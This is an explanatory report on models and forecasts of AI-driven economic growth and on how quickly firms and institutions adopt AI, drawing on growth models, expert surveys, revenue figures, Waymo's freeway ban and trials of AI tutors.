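growth rate = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − yearly wear and tear

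In Jones and Tonetti's figures for today's economy, people invest 20 per cent of output, each dollar of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year. At these rates, an economy where AI had replaced every worker would grow by 3 per cent a year, so replacing workers isn't enough by itself to cause explosive growth. But if people invested 40 per cent of output and each dollar of machines produced 80 cents a year, growth would be 27 per cent. Explosive growth therefore depends on AI workers being cheap compared with what they produce, and on people reinvesting much of the proceeds.

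Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), which Erdil and Besiroglu helped to develop, connects this process to computing power. Investment in chips and research increases the computing power available to AI, which lets AI do a larger share of tasks. The economy then produces more and can invest more. In the model, very rapid investment is expensive, because building a thousand chip factories at once costs more than building them one after another. Anyone can change the settings in an online version. The model's most debatable assumption is that more computing power eventually automates more tasks. If AI is bad at a job because it has had no chance to practise it, as Reed argues, more chips may not help much.

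### Research sectors that feed one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these loops. Better AI software helps people design better chips, and better chips run more AI researchers, which improve the software. Higher output also pays for more chips and more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

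A simplified version with only one kind of technology shows how this works:

machines' share of production + r × machines' share of research > 1

As before, r is the returns to research effort. "Machines" means anything the economy can build more of, including AI workers. Suppose machines account for 40 per cent of production and none of the research, and AI then takes over the same fraction of people's tasks in both. With an r of one-third, which Jones and Tonetti assume for the economy as a whole, AI would have to take over 64 per cent of those tasks to make growth explosive. That threshold falls to 38 per cent with an r of 1, and to 11 per cent with an r of 5, about what Davidson once estimated for AI chips.

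The full model has several technologies with different values of r. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account by the four economists, gives a threshold of 13 per cent if AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector. Automating 8 per cent of tasks would double the growth rate. Chips matter most because past research has improved them so readily. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much towards an explosion as automating one in ordinary production.

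In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, output becomes infinite within six years. But an economy only just past the threshold for such growth might take many decades to reach that point.

The 13 per cent figure depends on an elasticity of exactly 1, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledge rules out weak links. At that elasticity, an economy could become infinitely rich while people did 87 per cent of today's human tasks no faster than they do now. If tasks are complements, AI's work becomes less valuable as it becomes more plentiful, so the machines' shares in the formula shrink and growth slows again. Davidson and colleagues reply that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to offset this. That is reasonable, but the result then depends on the speed of automation, which their 13 per cent threshold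 does not measure.

### The assumptions side by side

| Model | Does AI take over all tasks? | How easily can tasks replace one another? | Can people build chips, energy and robots faster? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | No, about 5% in ten years | Matters little for small changes | Left out | 0.07 points a year of extra productivity growth |
| Jones and Tonetti, past trends continue | Eventually, almost all or never, depending on the version | Not easily (σ = 0.3) | Machines improve at their past rate | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
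| Jones and Tonetti, everything improves like computers | The same three versions | Not easily (σ = 0.3) | Machines improve much faster | Nearly 10% growth by 2040 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Nearly all | Matters less if few tasks are left | Yes, by reinvesting output | About a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 |
| GATE | Depends on computing power | The user can choose | Yes, but rushing costs more | Depends on the settings |
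| Davidson and colleagues | No, 13% is enough | Fairly easily (σ = 1) | Yes, and AI improves chip design too | Infinite output within six years in one simulation |

The size of the gain depends most on how easily tasks can replace one another, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If 90 per cent of the economy becomes infinitely productive, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 increases the gain from less than threefold to a thousandfold. At a σ of 1, the gain has no limit, however small the automated share.

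The evidence favours an elasticity of substitution below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour, and software still accounts for only about 2 per cent of GDP despite decades of falling computing costs. Such a low elasticity makes explosive growth at 13 per cent automation unlikely. But past estimates come from gradual changes, and people often find ways to do without a slow task when they have a strong reason to. Email, for example, made many postal deliveries unnecessary without making postal workers faster.

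If σ is well below 1, forecasts for the next 20 years depend mostly on how quickly machines improve and take over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti's two simulations use the same σ, yet growth in 2040 is a little over 2 per cent in one and nearly 10 per cent in the other. Whether the last 3 per cent of tasks will always need people makes no visible difference in the slower simulation for 75 years, but it eventually determines whether growth explodes or fades.

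In the basic formula, weak links limit how much larger the economy can get, but not how fast it gets there. A tenfold gain would mean growth of 26 per cent a year if it took 10 years, 8 per cent if it took 30 and less than 5 per cent if it took 50.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the pace of physical construction. If people can make chips and robots quickly, AI can take over physical tasks as well as thinking. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 per cent chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress, 65 per cent for better chip technology alone and 80 per cent for producing more chips alone. Producing more chips is the most likely of the three to sustain acceleration, but it is probably also the slowest because it needs new factories and power stations.

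In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. That would be a huge change, since an economy growing at 4.5 per cent for 15 years nearly doubles, while one growing at 2 per cent gets about a third larger. But it is far below what many people at AI companies expect. Moll and Imas quote Amodei's suggestion of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and another Anthropic researcher's advice to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. Anthropic's economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.

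### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed survey so far. They asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of very accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public about growth in the United States. They also asked what would happen if AI progress was "rapid", meaning that by 2030 AI did most thinking and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now.

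The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly growth. The last column gives the medians of the respondents' 10th and 90th percentile forecasts. Each respondent thought growth had a one-in-ten chance of falling below their 10th percentile and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding their 90th.

| Group | Growth around 2030 | Growth around 2050 | Around 2050 if AI progress is rapid | Low to high, if rapid |
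|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14 per cent chance, moderate progress 47 per cent and slow progress 39 per cent.

Some forecasts were very high, which the medians do not show. Karger and colleagues pooled each group's answers into a single distribution and capped growth at 10 per cent so that extreme answers would not dominate the measure of disagreement. For the AI experts in the rapid scenario, the 90th percentile reached that cap, and some forecasts were well above it.

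The economists' forecast for rapid progress is surprisingly low, given that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 in that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* calculates that annual growth of 3.5 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent would make the economy 25 per cent larger in 2050. In the weak-link formula, a gain of that size requires only 20 per cent of the economy to become infinitely productive if σ is 0.5, or about 40 per cent if σ is 0.3. The economists' written reasons suggest they expect firms to adopt AI slowly, power plants and datacentres to take years to build, and an ageing population and trade wars to offset some of the gains.

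Karger and colleagues also found that most of the disagreement was about how very capable AI would affect the economy, not how soon it would arrive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise traces the divide largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Faster AI progress alone may therefore not make the forecasts converge.

The survey is a limited guide to expert opinion. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 finished the survey, which took about eight hours and closed before most of the AI advances of 2026. Later polls asked simpler questions. In October the Financial Times asked 94 economists about the next ten years, and 54 per cent expected significant gains from AI in many or nearly all of the G20 economies, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. The answers don't show how large a gain the economists had in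 mind.

Macroeconomists surveyed in November by the Financial Times and the University of Chicago's Booth School expected growth to continue, with a recession most likely to start in 2029 or later. They thought a collapse in AI spending would be the most likely cause, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). AI could therefore reduce growth for a time even if the technology keeps improving, because investors may spend too much before the returns arrive.

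One public bet pays out if, by the end of 2033, American output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises within one year to at least 15 per cent above its previous peak. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against, which implies a chance of about 20 per cent. A single bet is weak evidence of what most people believe, but that chance is much higher than the survey medians would suggest.

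## How quickly people and institutions adopt AI

Many economists expect only modest growth even from very capable AI, partly because they think firms will adopt it slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*. They focus on diffusion, meaning the spread of a technology's use and the changes in work, firms and rules that make it useful. A company can release a better model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but a hospital that wants to rely on it still has to retrain staff and work out who is liable for mistakes.

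### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to its economic effects into four stages. The table follows Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI | Studies of whether users get more done | Models that are capable but unreliable |
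| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use the tools, and safety |
| Adaptation | Software made for each team or person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

On the invention stage, Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI has much room to surpass people at most tasks the way it has at chess. They predicted it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. That prediction is now in some doubt. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026, according to AFP. But Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* describes a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, where the professionals had been far ahead a year earlier.

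Turning a model into a product takes longer than a benchmark score suggests. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Some products also can't improve until people use them. According to the blog post *Lab vs. Life*, the program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person in history after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to learn from real roads at each step.

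For early adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The study's estimate of the effect on labour productivity follows from a simple product:

productivity gain = share of work hours that involve AI × extra output in those hours

The estimated gain in output was 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that people produce about 25 per cent more in each hour they use AI. If they used the same tools for a fifth of their working hours, with the same benefit per hour, the gain would be 5 per cent. Heavier use could therefore have a large effect even if models stopped improving.

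Narayanan gave the publisher Tim O'Reilly another example, that of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer and could do many things that ordinary models couldn't. About a year after their release, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 per cent of its paying users used them on a given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to reason, so users didn't have to learn anything new. Slow adoption that seems to result from people's habits can sometimes result from poor product design.

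Adaptation is the slowest stage because many people have to change together. Today, thousands of companies buy the same business software and adjust their work to fit it. Narayanan imagines developers using AI to generate different software for each team, but thinks this change will take decades however quickly models improve. Some institutions barely adapt. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the disadvantages of keeping it are well known.

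### Hospitals and other high-stakes work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which makes software for patient records, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

The sepsis tool was far simpler than a modern language model, so its failure is weak evidence about what AI can do in 2026. It is stronger evidence that hospitals have reason to run their own tests before they trust a developer's results. Those tests take time even when the product works.

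In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously be better at the job within five years. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than when Hinton made his prediction. The clinic adopted AI quickly, but it didn't replace its radiologists. Cheaper or better scans may have led doctors to order more of them.

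Surveys can also make adoption in medicine look deeper than it is. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI. Many of those uses were routine, such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

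They add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while rules and other outside constraints keep the slow parts slow. In law, faster work may not help society. If both sides in a lawsuit can file ten times as many documents, the lawyers are more productive, but the judge has more to read.

### Electric motors in factories

Electricity is the usual historical comparison. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts. The first factories to electrify often just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor, because they could then arrange the machines to suit the work instead of the shafts.

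DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, cites the economic historian Paul David's finding that factories took nearly half a century to reorganise in this way after the dynamo was invented in the 1870s. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that steam took nearly 50 years to show up in productivity statistics. Computers took less time to have an effect. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity surged in the late 1990s. The IMF (2025) expects AI's effects to arrive sooner than those of earlier general-purpose technologies, if computers are any guide.

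AI could spread faster than electric motors because a company doesn't need a new building to use it. *Lab vs. Life* also raises the possibility that AI will adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas people had to redesign jobs around earlier technologies. But factories gained little from fitting electric motors into their old systems.

But the comparison is least reliable on how much that first step saves. A cheaper engine couldn't save most factories much because power was a small part of their costs, whereas wages are a large part of most companies' costs. An AI system that could do a whole job in an unchanged office would save a lot of money at once, and the company could reorganise later.

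### The 2026 position

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, STABL, to study what slows AI's effects. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect the pace of its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI advances.

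Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. In medicine, the first group expects AI to cure nearly all diseases rapidly, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues think the second group has correctly identified the bottleneck but should also ask how regulators could make trials faster and what prevents computer simulations from replacing some of the tests.

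If institutions set the pace, and people can reform institutions, then the decades in the 2025 essay depend partly on political choices, which makes the forecast harder to pin down. The four statements that sum up the new position don't include a number of years. A government that wanted AI's benefits sooner could use the same analysis to identify what to reform.

### Is slow adoption an excuse?

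In *Dario Amodei*, an interview from early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Amodei that diffusion is "cope", an excuse people make when a model isn't good enough to do a job. Companies hire people all the time, although each hire is a risk and takes months to become useful. An AI system can read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and a company that likes one copy can add identical ones. If AI could really do the work, Patel argued, it should be easier to bring into a company than a person, yet employers around the world still pay people more than $50 trillion a year.

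Amodei replied that adoption does take time, but that AI is spreading much faster than any earlier technology. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A programmer can start using it almost immediately, but large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups do. Their lawyers have to approve it, it has to pass security checks, and executives have to explain the purchase to managers two levels down, who will introduce it to perhaps 3,000 programmers. Sometimes somebody also has to tell the model to change an old piece of software first.

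Start-ups and large companies can buy the same product, so a weakness in the model can't easily explain why one group starts later. At least some of the delay therefore comes from the organisations. However, the delay lasts months, and it is only a delay in buying a tool for work that programmers already do. Changing what a company makes, or how many people it employs, could take much longer.

Patel's argument is stronger for whole jobs. He tried for years to get language models to pick the best clips from a transcript but still hired people, because he could teach an employee to improve over time but not a model. More patience from lawyers would not fix that. Slow adoption can therefore have both causes, and a company that says it is "not ready for AI" may be describing either.

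Amodei guessed that trillions of dollars in revenue would follow a "country of geniuses" within one or two years, or five at most. He pointed out that Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two ahead, and would go bankrupt if it bought $1 trillion of computing a year and had only $800 billion in revenue. His caution about buying chips is good evidence that he takes the delay seriously, since someone who expected instant adoption would buy as many as possible. Anthropic has since become bolder. A November filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, according to Fortune.

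### New firms and closed laboratories

If established companies adopt AI slowly, new ones might replace them. *Lab vs. Life* raises this possibility, citing Uber, which grew by ignoring taxi laws. A firm that starts with AI has no old procedures to change and no existing staff to persuade. Similarly, countries with few rules could get ahead of slower ones.

Replacement takes time as well. A newcomer that started with 1 per cent of a market and doubled its share every year would need nearly six years to reach half. That is too slow for a transformation in months, but much faster than the half-century factories needed. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that safety concerns will still hold new firms back, through existing law, new rules, wary customers and fear of lawsuits. This is convincing for hospitals and airlines, but less so for advertising or software, where a newcomer needs nobody's permission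 and most mistakes do little harm.

A more basic objection is that AI could advance inside a laboratory before anyone else adopts it. An AI company can use its own tools to automate research, and the people who build them can change how they work in a week. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2025 that even self-improving AI would face limits outside its own design. A better algorithm doesn't provide the authority to approve a drug or access to a company's trade secrets.

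That answer works for benefits such as new medicines but less well for dangers, because some uses of AI need only one user. The attack Claude found on HAWK, a proposed signature standard, worked whether or not any other organisation had adopted the model. Narayanan and Kapoor would call for better defences, which also have to spread, though HAWK's designers withdrew it within a day.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that AI researchers were nowhere close to a self-improving system. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, makes that view harder to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it was more likely to be wrong if AI came to improve itself. Kapoor and colleagues now plan regular tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously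 rejected the papers leading agents wrote.

### Users and revenue

More than a billion people use AI in late 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor call the comparison misleading. Social networks like Instagram are little use until other people join, Netflix required a subscription, and Spotify was invitation-only at first. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work. ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users.

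They are also unconvinced by comparisons with the personal computer. Generative AI reached 40 per cent of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, whereas PCs reached 20 per cent within three. But PCs were expensive and people who bought one probably used it a lot, while anyone can try a chatbot for free. Measured by hours of use, AI may have spread more slowly than PCs did.

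Revenue is harder to dismiss as evidence of adoption, because people rarely keep paying for something they don't use. The table shows Anthropic's revenue. Figures up to 2025 come from Amodei's interview, and those for 2026 come from Fortune's report on a securities filing.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Up to $100 million |
| 2024 | Up to $1 billion |
| 2025 | $9 billion to $10 billion |
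| Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion, or $68 billion a year |

In early 2026 Amodei guessed that the company's revenue would grow somewhat less than tenfold a year. Tenfold growth from annualized revenue of $10 billion in January would have brought it to about $42 billion by the middle of the third quarter, and the company was well ahead of that pace. Growth then slowed, but another quarter at the latest growth rate would still bring revenue to about $100 billion a year.

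OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Next Web. Together the two companies were earning a little over $100 billion a year, or about 0.2 per cent of the $50 trillion that Patel says employers pay people. AI's share of the world's work could be larger, because AI is cheap. If AI cost a tenth of what a person would charge for the same work, that revenue would correspond to about 2 per cent of the world's work. Either way, these companies have grown extremely fast but still account for only a small share of the world's work.

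### Effects on firms and the economy

Executives report much less change than the revenue figures might suggest. Nine in ten of those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues (2026) had seen no effect from AI yet. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption in the United States was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They found some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations, but only small effects on total employment and productivity.

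American productivity has grown faster in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think the acceleration mostly began before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* is even more sceptical. Output per hour grew by about 2.5 per cent in the year to early 2026, but a measure of total factor productivity that adjusts for how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment grew by only 0.07 per cent.

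One year of that measure can't rule out a modest gain from AI. Firms may also look less productive while they learn to use a technology, since employees who spend a month redesigning their work produce little in that month. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest agents. They think large, lasting effects on productivity are likely in the future.

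So far, building data centres has affected the economy more visibly than using AI has. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without this construction. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about 2.5 per cent of US GDP, or $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, this was 1.3 per cent of GDP above the earlier trend. But about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which don't count towards American output, so Furman estimates that the building boom raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent.

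Share prices rose with the boom, which also made people richer and more willing to spend. Adding this effect brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. If the building boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point the next year by the model's estimate, not enough to cause a recession. In *What If?*, Furman warns that this model tends to show small responses, partly because economists estimated it from calm periods.

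These figures measure what people spend on building AI and what they spend because their shares have risen, but not the work that AI does. Neither a low nor a high figure for construction therefore shows whether AI is useful. Furman thinks AI has started to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Epoch AI has found that official statistics also miss part of the AI sector's income, but the missing amount is probably too small to hide an economic transformation. Even if the statistics had missed all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, adding it would make the American economy only about 0.3 per cent larger.

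### Waymo's driverless cars

Driverless cars from Alphabet's Waymo seem to be a clear case of a technology that works better than people but has barely begun to replace them. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. The cars give more than half a million rides a week.

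All the miles in Waymo's analysis amount to less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the more than 3 trillion miles that people in the United States drive each year. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example of people protecting the status quo at the expense of progress.

Events in November 2026 complicate that account. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a section closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops.

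The regulator was responding to a real weakness, so rules weren't simply holding back a finished product. The cars can do very well on average over 270 million miles and still handle a rare situation badly. Because Waymo's cars share software, the whole fleet can misread road closures in the way a single human driver might, and a regulator can reasonably stop every car at once. The shared software should also help afterwards, because one good update can correct the whole fleet.

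If Waymo's safety record on freeways is similar to its overall record, the ban will lead to some people being hurt in ordinary cars when they would otherwise have taken a driverless one. Regulators get blamed for crashes involving vehicles they allowed, but rarely for crashes those vehicles would have prevented. That pressure would slow adoption even if driverless cars were safer on every kind of road.

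### Three trials of AI tutors

In schools, AI tutors have sometimes helped students, sometimes made little difference and sometimes apparently done harm. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 measured the effect of giving students access to an AI tutor. The table gives their results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores vary.

| Trial | How students used the tutor | Result |
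|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone (Google DeepMind) | Teachers led its use for eight weeks | Mathematics scores 0.26 higher |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee (Oreopoulos and Low) | Available within Khan Academy, but students seldom used it | Small gains, similar to those without the AI tutor |
| A US university, 30 instructors (Liu and colleagues) | Available in some sections of a course | Final grades 0.37 lower |

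A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average student up to about the 60th percentile, while a loss of 0.37 would move the same student down to about the 36th. Google DeepMind equates the gain in Sierra Leone to more than a year of typical progress.

The trials used different tools with students of different ages, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the setting. The Tennessee result is the easiest to interpret, because students who seldom open a tutor can't learn much from it. A better model wouldn't have changed that unless it gave them a reason to log in. In Sierra Leone, teachers made the tutor part of the lesson, which may be why it helped, although stronger students gained most.

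The university result is more worrying for people who expect better AI to fix everything. Students may have let the tutor do work they needed to practise themselves. If so, a more capable tutor could make the problem worse, because it could do more of that work. A school could redesign its assignments or have teachers supervise the sessions, but it would first have to test which changes helped, and each trial takes at least part of a school year.
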